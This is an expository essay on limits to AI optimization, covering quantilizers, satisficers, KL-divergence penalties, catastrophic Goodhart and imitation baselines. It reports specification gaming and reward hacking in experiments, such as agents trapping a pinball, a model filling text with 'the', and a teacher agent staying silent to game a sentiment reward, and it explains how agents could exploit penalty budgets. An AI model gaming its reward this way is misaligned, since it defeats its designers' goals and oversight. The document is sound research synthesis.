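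John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, made a similar conjecture about optimization, which turned out to be false. He conjectured that observing N more bits lets an agent exert at most N more bits of optimization. He measured optimization by giving the agent a randomly chosen goal and asking how much somebody could learn about the goal from the outcome. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. An agent that has to guess the password gets through about once in a million billion attempts, so on average it conveys about a billionth of a bit. An agent that has seen the password conveys a million bits, although it has observed only 50 more.

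A smaller counterexample needs only one bit of observation. The agent chooses a long binary number, which reaches the outcome only if its last digit matches a hidden bit. About half of the agent's numbers get through if it can't see the hidden bit, and nearly all do if it can. Seeing that bit therefore roughly doubles the amount of information conveyed, however long the number is.

This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which limits how much observation can help an agent make an outcome predictable. Wentworth was asking how much observation can help an agent reach a goal. An agent that doesn't know the password can already make the outcome very predictable, because nearly every attempt produces a blank message. The entropy is then almost as low as possible, but the agent still can't get the outcome it wants.

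For any particular goal, there is still a limit to how much an observation can help. An agent that can't see an N-bit observation can guess it at random and act as the informed agent would if that guess were right. The guess will be right once in 2ᴺ attempts on average, so the informed agent's chance of success is at most 2ᴺ times the best chance without the observation. Going from one in a million to certainty takes at least 20 bits, just as opening the safe does. The million-bit channel is also within this limit, because the password multiplies the chance of delivering any one message by 2⁵⁰.

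In practice this limit is very loose. An ordinary photograph contains millions of bits, and the hard part is finding the right 20. A few well-chosen bits are powerful mainly because other people have arranged the world so that they are. Banks, for example, move money for anyone who has the password. One respondent to Wentworth's conjecture made this point by adding up what an agent has to know about how the lock works as well as its key. Written out in full, that knowledge always exceeded the optimization it allowed. But laws and locks are regular, so a short description usually covers them, and the respondent doubted that any strict limit would hold once an agent could use such a description.

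An agent controlling a chaotic system must keep gathering information, because small uncertainties grow at a roughly steady rate. Touchette and Lloyd showed that if these uncertainties double at every step, a controller whose own actions don't shrink them must observe at least one bit per step to keep them from growing. Kwa assumed that disturbances in the weather double every four days. At that rate, predicting the weather 40 days further ahead would require knowing its present state about 1,000 times as precisely.

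That is a severe limit on an agent that must act once and wait. It is much milder for one that can keep watching and correcting, because a system that magnifies small disturbances also magnifies small pushes. Touchette and Lloyd discuss a method that waits for a chaotic system to drift close to a target and then keeps it there with tiny adjustments. (Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, left controllers with memory and learning for future work.)

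The required rate is the sum of the rates for each separately unstable part of the system, so no agent could steer every atom in Kwa's box of gas. But an agent that only wanted most of the gas in the left half could use a piston.

### The case for practical limits

None of these theoretical limits comes close to ruling out the goals that people worry about. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that practical limits are much tighter. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because every stage between inventing a method and getting people to use it has a speed limit.

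In an interview with EFF, a digital rights group, Narayanan gave two reasons why AI won't become much better than human professionals at most tasks. Some tasks are limited by existing knowledge. Doctors are held back by how little medical research has learned about the body, not by slow thinking. In other tasks, people are already close to the best possible performance. He doubted that any text, however clever, could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe.

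Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that these tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance limits performance, and that people are already near that limit.

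*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from May 2026, argued that events had falsified these predictions or soon would. On forecasting, the evidence that Astral Codex Ten collected in the summer of 2026 was more evenly balanced. In a recent tournament of about fifty questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, people took the top two places and an AI came third. The best professional forecasters scored 36 on the site's scale, and the blog estimated that the best AI systems scored about 31. The AI scores were rising by 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would match the best professionals' score in about six months.

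Scott Alexander, the blog's author, says the real test is whether they then keep rising. If they level off near 36, that would suggest Narayanan and Kapoor are right about chance. Alexander disagrees with the pair in general but hadn't found a decisive refutation of this prediction, and he expected a clear answer within two years.

Another of Alexander's examples shows a different limit: a good forecaster can't win more than other people are prepared to lose. The founder of a forecasting company said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Alexander asked whether it could repeat that rate of return, which would make the founder one of the richest people in the world. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money.

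But a limit on how well an agent can forecast events doesn't necessarily limit how much it can influence them. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss better than half the time, but a person can choose to place the coin heads up instead of tossing it. Forecasters in a tournament aren't supposed to affect the events, whereas an agent with a goal can make the outcome predictable by bringing it about. The prediction about persuasion is therefore the more relevant of the two, and there is less public evidence on it.

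*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects to the whole approach. The group expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thought the resulting systems would make any calculation of what AI can't do irrelevant. It has since shortened its forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, it thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development. Such systems might overcome limits that come from poor methods or missing knowledge. They couldn't predict a truly random event, but they might find a way to avoid depending on it.

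The same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the case for limits in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, with more emphasis on how capable AI is becoming. They expect rapid progress to continue and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

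That is roughly what we would expect from the forty-step example, since progress should be much faster where work is easy to check. The gap isn't permanent, because better judgement about whether half-finished research is going well would also serve as a check.

Checks also have to be quick if they are to make an improbable result easy to reach. If an attempt takes a second, the 80 attempts in that example take less than a minute and a half. If each is a year-long clinical trial, they take 80 years one after another, or about seven if researchers can work on all forty steps at once. Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as an example of such a bottleneck, because AI may speed up drug discovery while trials still take years. They don't regard the delay as fixed, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. Each improvement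 of this kind would make the same improbable result easier for anyone to reach, including an agent with a badly chosen goal.

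## The view that a limit must be built in

If the practical limits on agents keep loosening, designers who want a limit will have to build one themselves. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known design, the quantilizer, in 2015. Like Yudkowsky, Taylor started from the problem that people can't write down everything they care about, so they give an agent a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the design, gives the example of an agent told to cure cancer that lowers cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. An agent that maximizes its proxy will do this if that gets the best score. A quantilizer probably won't, as long as such plans are very unlikely under its baseline.

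### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer starts with a baseline distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by their expected proxy score and discards all but the best fraction q. Then it picks at random from the remaining actions, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. If q is 1, it copies the baseline. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring action that the baseline allows.

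The fraction q is a share of baseline probability, not of the number of actions. An agent therefore can't fill the top of the ranking by inventing thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan, because the baseline sets their total probability.

The actions that remain have a total baseline probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to one. (An action on the borderline keeps only the part of its probability that fits.) If P(a) is an action's baseline probability and Q(a) is the chance that the quantilizer takes it, then for every action:

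Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm that an action does, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the baseline / q

This holds even if the designers don't know what the harm is. Suppose the baseline is the set of plans firefighters might come up with to get someone out of a building. One plan in a million uses explosives, and it has the highest proxy score. A maximizer chooses that plan every time. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring plans in every million, so it chooses the explosives once in 10,000 times. If several plans could lead to the same disaster, the bound applies to the disaster's total probability.

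The cap restricts good plans as much as bad ones. A brilliant rescue that firefighters would think of once in a million times also has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being chosen. If the baseline already carries a 1% risk of disaster, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 could cause one every time without breaking its guarantee. The protection is therefore useful only against disasters much rarer than q. It also covers only a single choice, because the factors can multiply over a series of choices.

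### Caution about errors in the proxy

If each action's probability is capped at 1/q times its baseline probability, no policy gets a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer. An agent gets the best average by giving the highest-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The chosen actions then make up the top-scoring fraction q of the baseline probability, so the agent is a quantilizer.

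To see why anyone would want this kind of cap, suppose the designers know that the proxy overrates actions by k points on average across the baseline, but they have no idea which actions it overrates. Imagine that an adversary gets to decide. The adversary could overrate a one-in-a-million action by a million times k, and the average error would still be only k. A maximizer that picked this action would lose all of those points. Whatever the agent's policy, the adversary does best by putting the whole error on the action whose probability the agent has multiplied most. A quantilizer never multiplies any probability by more than 1/q, so it loses at most k/q:

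guaranteed true value = average proxy score − k/q

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten one in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even if we don't trust any particular apple. Someone who searches hard for the apple that looks best by a faulty standard may end up choosing only from bad ones.

The best value of q depends on how large the errors are. In this example, all the figures are invented:

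| q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed value if k is 1 | Guaranteed value if k is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the baseline) | 50 | 49 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 63 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 90 | −10 | −410 |

The proxy score keeps rising as q falls, and it is the only one of these columns the designers can observe. Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering q seems to improve performance while it increases the risk, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. They also ask how anyone would estimate the average error.

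The assumption of an adversary also explains why quantilizers don't cut off the very top of the range, where the strangest actions should be. This question is indexed in GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a forum's list of posts on the subject. If the errors could be anywhere, dropping the highest-scoring actions lowers the score without improving the guarantee. But if the designers have reason to think that errors grow quickly towards the top, dropping those actions can be the better policy.

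### Carey's experiments

Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading proxies. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, first trained agents to maximize each proxy, and all three found a way to score well while failing at the real task:

| Task | Real aim | Proxy | What the maximizer did |
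|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive out of a valley to the finish line quickly | How far right the car is at each step | Stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't finish |
| Hopper | Keep a simulated robot hopping forwards | Average forward lean | Leaned forwards and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score well without trapping the ball | Score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept bouncing |

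The baseline in each task was human play, with 901 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by proxy score, kept the best fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. For comparison, another network imitated all the attempts. Carey gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5 when describing the method, but reports results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each.

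The quantilizers did better at the real aim than the maximizers on all three tasks, but they compared less favourably with plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger q were hardly better than the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract is more favourable, describing quantilization as outperforming the baselines on these tasks.

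Video Pinball is the awkward case because it is the only one of the three tasks where the theory provides a guarantee. Carey offers two general reasons why practice might depart from theory. The networks learned from a sample of human play instead of the full baseline distribution, and they imitated that sample imperfectly. The sample sizes make the first reason quite plausible. The best 1% of the 380 pinball games is only about four games, compared with about 38 attempts for Hopper.

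So the experiments are good evidence that imitating people is safer than maximizing a bad proxy, but much weaker evidence that ranking people's attempts by the proxy adds anything.

### Picking the best of many answers

Developers of language models already use something close to a quantilizer. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a second model, the reward model, scores them and picks the highest. An answer can be picked only if it appears among the N, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it would be in a single attempt. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q at 0.01, but its picks score slightly lower on average. The best of 100 answers averages about the 99th percentile, while a random pick from the top 1% averages 99.5.

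*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that this method can be optimal for a well-chosen N, if the original model produces good answers often enough. When N is large, the method suffers from reward hacking, picking answers that score well without being good. The guarantee in the invented table above follows this pattern, improving at first and then collapsing. The paper also proposes an algorithm that is more pessimistic where the reward model is uncertain, and proves that its performance doesn't degrade as N grows.

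*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also combines best-of-N with pessimism. Its theoretical model assumes that the reward model judges the relevant features of an answer correctly and errs only because of unfamiliar features. If designers know this, they don't have to guard against an adversary who could put errors anywhere. They can distrust unfamiliar answers and search harder among the rest, which a plain cap would not allow.

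*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general argument for some kind of limit. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of information about the true goal, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy will cause a catastrophe, and would have done better to ignore it. But an agent under a tight enough constraint can do better than one that ignores the proxy, a result the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem implies that even a bad proxy can be useful, but it establishes only that a good level of constraint exists. Designers would still have to find that level without being able to measure the true goal.

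### Hidden benefits and hidden harms

Carey's theory divides an action's true value into the proxy score and a hidden part the proxy leaves out. It assumes that when people act as they usually do, the hidden part lowers the true value by no more than k on average, because a teacher may forget to mention a mistake but shouldn't also make it all the time. But this assumption isn't enough to make a quantilizer safe. Which policy has the best guarantee depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

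If hidden harms can be enormous but hidden benefits have a limit, quantilizing has the best guarantee. Taylor's original result covers the case with no hidden benefits. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either maximizing or plain imitation is best. Maximizing can be best here because pursuing the highest score risks only a fixed loss. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

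Hidden benefits could make an agent more dangerous by concealing harm. Suppose that half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 points, and the other half do hidden harm of 1,000. The hidden effects average zero, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless. But if the harmful half scores better on the proxy, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 will choose only harmful actions and lose 1,000 points every time. The proof still holds, because the baseline's expected harm was 500 and the quantilizer has only doubled it. The designers' mistake was to subtract the benefits when they measured the harm.

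Ordinary actions may well be like this. Someone who stops for a coffee slightly changes who meets whom that day, and over decades the consequences could be huge in either direction. MIRI lists such cases among the known weaknesses of quantilizers. In the February 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, Carey thought that unlimited effects in both directions were the realistic assumption for a fully general, autonomous agent. That leaves only imitation, which could produce an AI that thinks faster than a person but no better.

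This objection probably applies less often than it seems to. The quantilizer in the example loses because the harmful actions also score well. If a plan's proxy score is unrelated to its remote consequences, the top-scoring 1% of plans will have the same mix of good and bad consequences as the rest, and the quantilizer will do no worse than the baseline. But an agent that could predict remote consequences might score a plan highly because of a chain of events that no person would have foreseen. The hidden effects would then no longer be independent of the score, so the danger grows with the agent's ability to forecast.

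For narrower tasks, Carey thought Taylor's assumptions might be reasonable if four conditions held. Doing somewhat better than a person must be enough. The designers must express everything important in either the proxy or the demonstrations. The agent must not make rare, unseen benefits rarer. And the proxy must rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to make departing from imitation worthwhile. Carey left open whether any important task meets all four conditions.

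Simply adding imitation to the agent's score is no substitute for a cap. Carey points out that an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the proxy and its resemblance to human behaviour still tends to settle on a single action. If people would almost never take that exact action, the possible hidden loss has no limit. (A penalty on KL divergence does spread out the agent's choices, but it limits only an average.)

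### Where a safe baseline comes from

All these guarantees compare the quantilizer with its baseline, so they are only as good as the baseline. Kwa and Habryka's dispute about the burning building suggests basing it on ordinary human behaviour rather than physics, but a designer still needs a source for the probabilities of that behaviour.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn considered using a text predictor as the baseline for a quantilizer. The prompt would describe a good person who wants to do the task, and the model would continue with that person's plan. The quantilizer would draw many such plans and use one of the best. Even a single draw carries some risk, because the model might continue as someone who wrongly believes they are good.

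Jermyn's main objection was that drawing more plans makes the method more powerful and more dangerous for the same reason. A single plan from an ordinary good person is unlikely to end the world, but also unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. With more draws, the model might produce the work of a biologist more brilliant than any who exists, or of a real biologist on their best day. It might also produce the work of a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. If all three are about equally rare in the baseline, a cap can't rule out the AI's work without also ruling out the biologists' work.

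The gain in power is also expensive. Choosing the best of 100 plans gives at most 6.6 bits of optimization power, and each extra bit doubles the number of plans to search, as in the blind search for a forty-step plan. Jermyn suspected that developers would do better to spend the money on a larger model. One commenter replied that developers could train a second model on the plans that pass the filter, to avoid repeating the search each time. The same commenter thought Jermyn had made the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are supposed to be safer than agents that search without any human baseline, not safer than the baseline itself.

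Another difficulty is that a better predictor can leave the quantilizer less room to improve on the person being predicted. Suppose the predictor assigns a 99.9% chance to the person taking one particular action. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer must then take that action at least 90% of the time, because all the other actions together have a baseline probability of 0.1%, which the cap lets it raise to no more than 10%. Those other actions are also the part of the baseline we have least reason to trust, since they may reflect the predictor's mistakes more than anything the person might really do.

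Designers could get around this by varying the situation. They could ask what the person would do if the options were in a different order, if the room were slightly warmer, or if a random word had just come to mind, and then use the whole range of answers as the baseline. People often miss a good plan only because it didn't occur to them, and these variations could bring it to mind. But some variations make the decision worse. For example, someone deciding whether to wear a jacket needs to know the actual temperature. The designers would have to choose variations that suit the task, and that choice would again depend on their judgement of what is harmless.

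### Aiming for a set level

Another way to build in a limit is to change the goal, so that the agent aims for a certain level of achievement and has no reason to go beyond it. The economist Herbert Simon named this satisficing in the 1950s. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups satisficers with quantilizers as "limited optimization", a safeguard for cases where human overseers fail to notice bad behaviour during training. It describes a satisficer as taking the first action that exceeds some threshold.

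Which action that is depends on the order in which the agent considers its options. If it draws actions at random from the baseline until one is good enough, it behaves like an Outcome Pump with unlimited resets, and its influence grows as the threshold gets harder to meet. A satisficer therefore has a fixed target but a variable cap on its influence, while a quantilizer keeps the cap fixed and may miss the target. The two can be identical when the target is easy, but when it is very hard, only the quantilizer is still under a meaningful limit.

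MIRI also raises the problem that building a maximizer to do the work is an effective way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer will rarely build one if doing so is rare in its baseline, but Demski and Garrabrant see no special reason for it to give the agents it does build the same limit it has.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, developed a more careful version of aiming for a level. The user gives their agent a range of acceptable totals for several quantities instead of a single score to raise. For example, the user might ask it to buy ten apples or oranges in all for at most one euro each. Before it starts, the agent uses a model of its environment to work out which totals are achievable. After every step, it shifts and shrinks the acceptable range so that it stays achievable from the new situation.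 They proved that this method always fulfils the user's request if the request was achievable at the start and the model is correct.

Because there are usually many ways to meet such a request, the agent can use the remaining freedom to prefer cautious actions. This is an advantage over a maximizer, which has to take whatever action scores highest. However, the guarantee covers only averages. An agent that bought twenty pieces of fruit half the time and none the other half would also average ten. The guarantee also doesn't limit how strange the agent's methods may be. That is left to the rules for preferring cautious actions, which Dima and colleagues describe as heuristic.

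The target also has to be achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies an agent that chooses repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. To value an option, the agent subtracts the target from the option's average payoff and multiplies the result by the option's share of past attempts. Suppose that option A pays 8 on average and accounts for half the attempts, while option B pays 5 and accounts for a tenth. If the target is 7, A is worth 1 × 0.5, or 0.5, and B is worth −2 × 0.1, or −0.2, so the agent stays with A. If the target is 10, A is worth −1 and B is worth −0.5, so the agent switches to B, although B pays less. Trying B more often then lowers its value, so the agent eventually switches again. The paper finds that the agent never settles on an option when the target is too high. An impossible target therefore makes an agent that was supposed to stop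 at "good enough" keep experimenting, which is worrying if its experiments could do harm.

An agent given a target won't necessarily keep to it, either. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple tasks. In one, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes lowered it by an average of one unit per step. Adding a unit earned one point. Once the quantity was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points per step for each unit of the difference, so there was nothing to gain by overshooting. The other tasks included keeping two quantities near their targets and harvesting a resource that grows back. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 100 steps each.

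The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, and in some trials they succeeded throughout. In others they began to ignore one of the objectives, repeat their own earlier choices, or add larger and larger amounts long after passing the target. This happened even though they had plenty of memory left for the conversation and every prompt included the rules and the points they had just lost. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified these patterns partly by reading the logs. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. But the failures illustrate a practical difference between the two kinds of limit. These models had to apply the target themselves at every step, whereas a quantilizer's cap comes from how it samples its actions and doesn't depend on the agent continuing to respect it.

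## Why a penalty on average deviation can fail

A quantilizer's cap applies to each action separately, but KL divergence is an average over everything an agent does, so an agent can make a few actions much more likely and still keep the average low.

Suppose an action has a baseline chance of one in a billion, and an agent takes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The action is now ten million times as likely, which counts as 16.1 nats whenever the agent takes it. Since that happens only 1% of the time, it adds 0.16 nats to the average, and the slightly lower chance of everything else brings the total down to 0.15. Biasing a fair coin to land heads 77% of the time also produces a divergence of 0.15 nats. A rule that no action may become more than 100 times as likely as its baseline would limit this action's chance to one in ten million.

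Rarity also gives much less protection under an average than under a cap. An agent with a budget of one nat could take the one-in-a-billion action about 6% of the time. If the action were a billion times rarer, the agent could still take it about 2.7% of the time, whereas under a cap its maximum chance would fall by a factor of a billion.

An agent penalized for divergence still needs a reason to make such an action more likely. By the formula from earlier, it multiplies the action's odds by exp(v/c), where v is how much more the action is worth than the alternatives and c is the penalty per nat of divergence. For the action's probability to reach 1%, v has to be about 16 times c. The penalty is therefore weakest when the proxy gives huge scores to very rare actions.

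### Heavy and light tails

Developers trained most AI assistants of the early 2020s with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They asked people to compare or rate a model's answers and trained a reward model to predict those judgements. They then trained the language model to score well on the reward model, while penalizing it for KL divergence from its starting version.

The reward model is a proxy, so each score is the answer's true value plus some error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) asks whether the penalty can keep that error from spoiling the result. Whether it can depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

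A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In symbols, for every t > 0:

e^(tx) × (chance of exceeding x) → ∞ as x grows

Otherwise the tail is light, as with the bell curve. A score that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ has a heavy tail.

To exploit a heavy tail, an agent picks a very high score t and raises the chance of exceeding it to c/t, for some number c. The average score then rises by roughly c or more, because the agent gets at least t points on a fraction c/t of occasions. The divergence is about

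(c/t) × log (c / (t × baseline chance of exceeding t))

As t grows, the factor c/t shrinks towards zero, and with a heavy tail the logarithm grows too slowly to make up for it. This table uses the 1/x³ tail. The last column gives the most that the same divergence could add if the scores followed a bell curve instead.

| Score to exceed | Baseline chance | New chance | Rise in average score | KL divergence | Largest rise with a bell curve |
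|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | Over 10 | 0.15 nats | 0.55 standard deviations |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | Over 100 | 0.003 nats | 0.08 standard deviations |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | One in a million | Over 1,000 | 0.00005 nats | 0.01 standard deviations |

Kwa and colleagues proved that this works for any heavy-tailed score with a finite average. An agent can raise the average to any level while keeping the divergence below any limit above zero. They also showed that a language model can do this, because it builds an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. By choosing the right probabilities for each token, it can produce any mix of complete answers.

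If the true value has a light tail, a tiny divergence hardly changes its average. The model's score can therefore go to infinity while its answers are no more useful, on average, than the original model's. This failure is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In the theorem, the catastrophe is only that training achieves nothing. But if rare answers could do enormous harm, the same arithmetic means that a small divergence wouldn't rule out a large increase in average harm.

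The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. If the score is heavy-tailed, there is no best policy. Multiplying each baseline probability by exp(value/c) gives an infinite total however large c is, so the agent can always gain by aiming for something rarer and higher-scoring. Kwa and colleagues thought ordinary training would more likely let the score and the divergence grow together, which might still improve the true value. They were more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence near a fixed target. A model already at the target can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can free up divergence for them by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

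Kwa and colleagues deliberately produced this failure in a small language model, Pythia 1B. They used a reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often an answer contained the word "the". The software adjusted the penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many "the"s. By the end it wrote little else, and its proxy score had passed a billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this, as they point out, but it can also erase real differences between extreme outcomes. An agent that trades shares, for example, has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both are clipped to the same reward.

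### When the penalty works

The result is much better if the true value and the error are independent and both have light tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty then raises the true value without limit, if the true value has no upper bound. Suppose both follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 2 for the true value and 1 for the error. The true value accounts for four fifths of the score's variance, and therefore for four fifths of any rise in the score. A divergence of 10 nats can raise the score by 10 points, 8 of which come from a rise in the true value.

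The error's independence from the true value matters as much as its tail. In one counterexample, the true value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's error has a standard deviation of 2 for middling answers, those with a true value between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. All the tails are light, and the error averages zero at every level of quality. But a score above 6 is over a million times as likely to come from a middling answer with a large positive error as from an excellent answer. Pushing for ever higher scores therefore brings the true value back to zero.

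Changing the penalty wouldn't remove the underlying problem. If an agent conditions on a score above some threshold, as the Outcome Pump would, a heavy-tailed error still accounts for more and more of the score as the threshold rises. The catastrophe principle applies here too, because the most likely explanation for a huge score is one huge error.

Picking the best of N answers caps the increase in any answer's probability at a factor of N. Kwa and colleagues simulated this method with N up to 65,536. With bell-curve errors, the true value kept rising as N grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first, but in five of six combinations it began to fall when N reached about 100 or 1,000 (7 to 10 bits of selection). With the heaviest tail they tried, it never rose noticeably. A cap limits how much worse than the baseline the result can be, but it can't make a bad proxy informative.

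### Tests on reward models

Whether any of this affects real systems depends on what kind of errors their reward models make. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They used them to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens each and 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 2.

The smaller model's scores for random strings closely followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Llama's texts are the more relevant sample because nobody would use a random token generator as a baseline.

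Samples of this size can't reveal much about events rarer than one in 30,000, so they also ran a search that altered texts step by step to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama had almost no chance of writing it. A model that produced this text 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points. The exploit in the theorem requires a large gain for a small divergence.

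This is reasonable evidence that those two models had light tails, although it concerns the scores rather than the errors alone, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts. However, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2023 that true quality eventually falls as a model optimizes harder against a reward model. Independent, light-tailed errors wouldn't cause that decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspected that the errors weren't independent, and that answers with large errors tended to be bad. They concluded that the KL penalty alone couldn't explain why RLHF had worked as well as it had.

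### An imitator that can't rule things out

Even with a well-behaved proxy, the baseline may be faulty. Developers would like to keep an agent close to the behaviour of people they trust, but they usually have a model that imitates people instead. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argued in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that keeping an agent close to the imitator doesn't keep it close to the people.

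Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button, and the imitator assigns a 1% chance to pressing it. The operator's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so by the usual standard of training this is an excellent imitation. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but it presses the button 1% of the time, so its divergence from the operator is infinite.

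An imitator makes this kind of mistake because it should be uncertain about what the person would do in a situation unlike anything in its data, and so should spread its probability over many possibilities. Cohen and colleagues studied an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis about the person that can be written as a computer program. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight, and the imitator then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the person's past actions well. It is especially slow to rule out behaviour that is simple to describe, such as maximizing a reward.

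Their main theorem is that once something happens for the first time, there is a policy that obtains nearly the highest possible reward while its divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, stays below a fixed limit. That limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward, the new event and one number related to the target reward, plus a small constant. It doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or how safely the people behaved.

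For any hypothesis about the person, the proof constructs a twin that makes identical predictions until the new event and then predicts that the person will maximize the reward. The twin's program is only slightly longer, say by 20 bits, so it starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights stays the same until then. Every hypothesis has such a twin, so when the event comes, the imitator assigns a probability of at least one in a million to reward maximization from that point on. An agent that switches to reward maximization then has a total divergence of at most 20 bits.

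A cap and an average also give very different results here. Suppose the imitator gives the switch exactly a one-in-a-million chance. A cap of 100 on the agent's whole course of action would limit that chance to one in 10,000. A KL budget of the same size, log₂ 100 or 6.6 bits, would allow it to rise to about 38%.

The agent can wait a long time for a strange event, because imitating people in the meantime saves its budget. More training data doesn't help much. It makes the simplest remaining new event harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. For example, an agent's trillionth step is unprecedented but takes very few words to describe.

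Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, works much worse than KL divergence as a penalty. An agent allowed a distance of 1% can shift 1% of its probability to the highest-reward action, however improbable that action was under the baseline. This is true even if the baseline perfectly copies the trusted person. KL divergence at least prevents the agent from taking actions to which the baseline gives zero probability.

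### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by Mixtral. A separate program rewarded the teacher from 0 to 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. The baseline was Mixtral's own prediction of what the teacher would write. An ordinary penalty was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it or never learned anything, so the researchers built a network that couldn't exceed a fixed total divergence from the baseline over the 256-token conversation. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10. The researchers discarded one of the four because the agent hadn't learned to get much reward.

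The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and a conversation of empty turns had room for many such replies. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its allowed deviation early on to establish the silence. Mixtral then assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing it added very little deviation. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it managed this strategy only part of the time.

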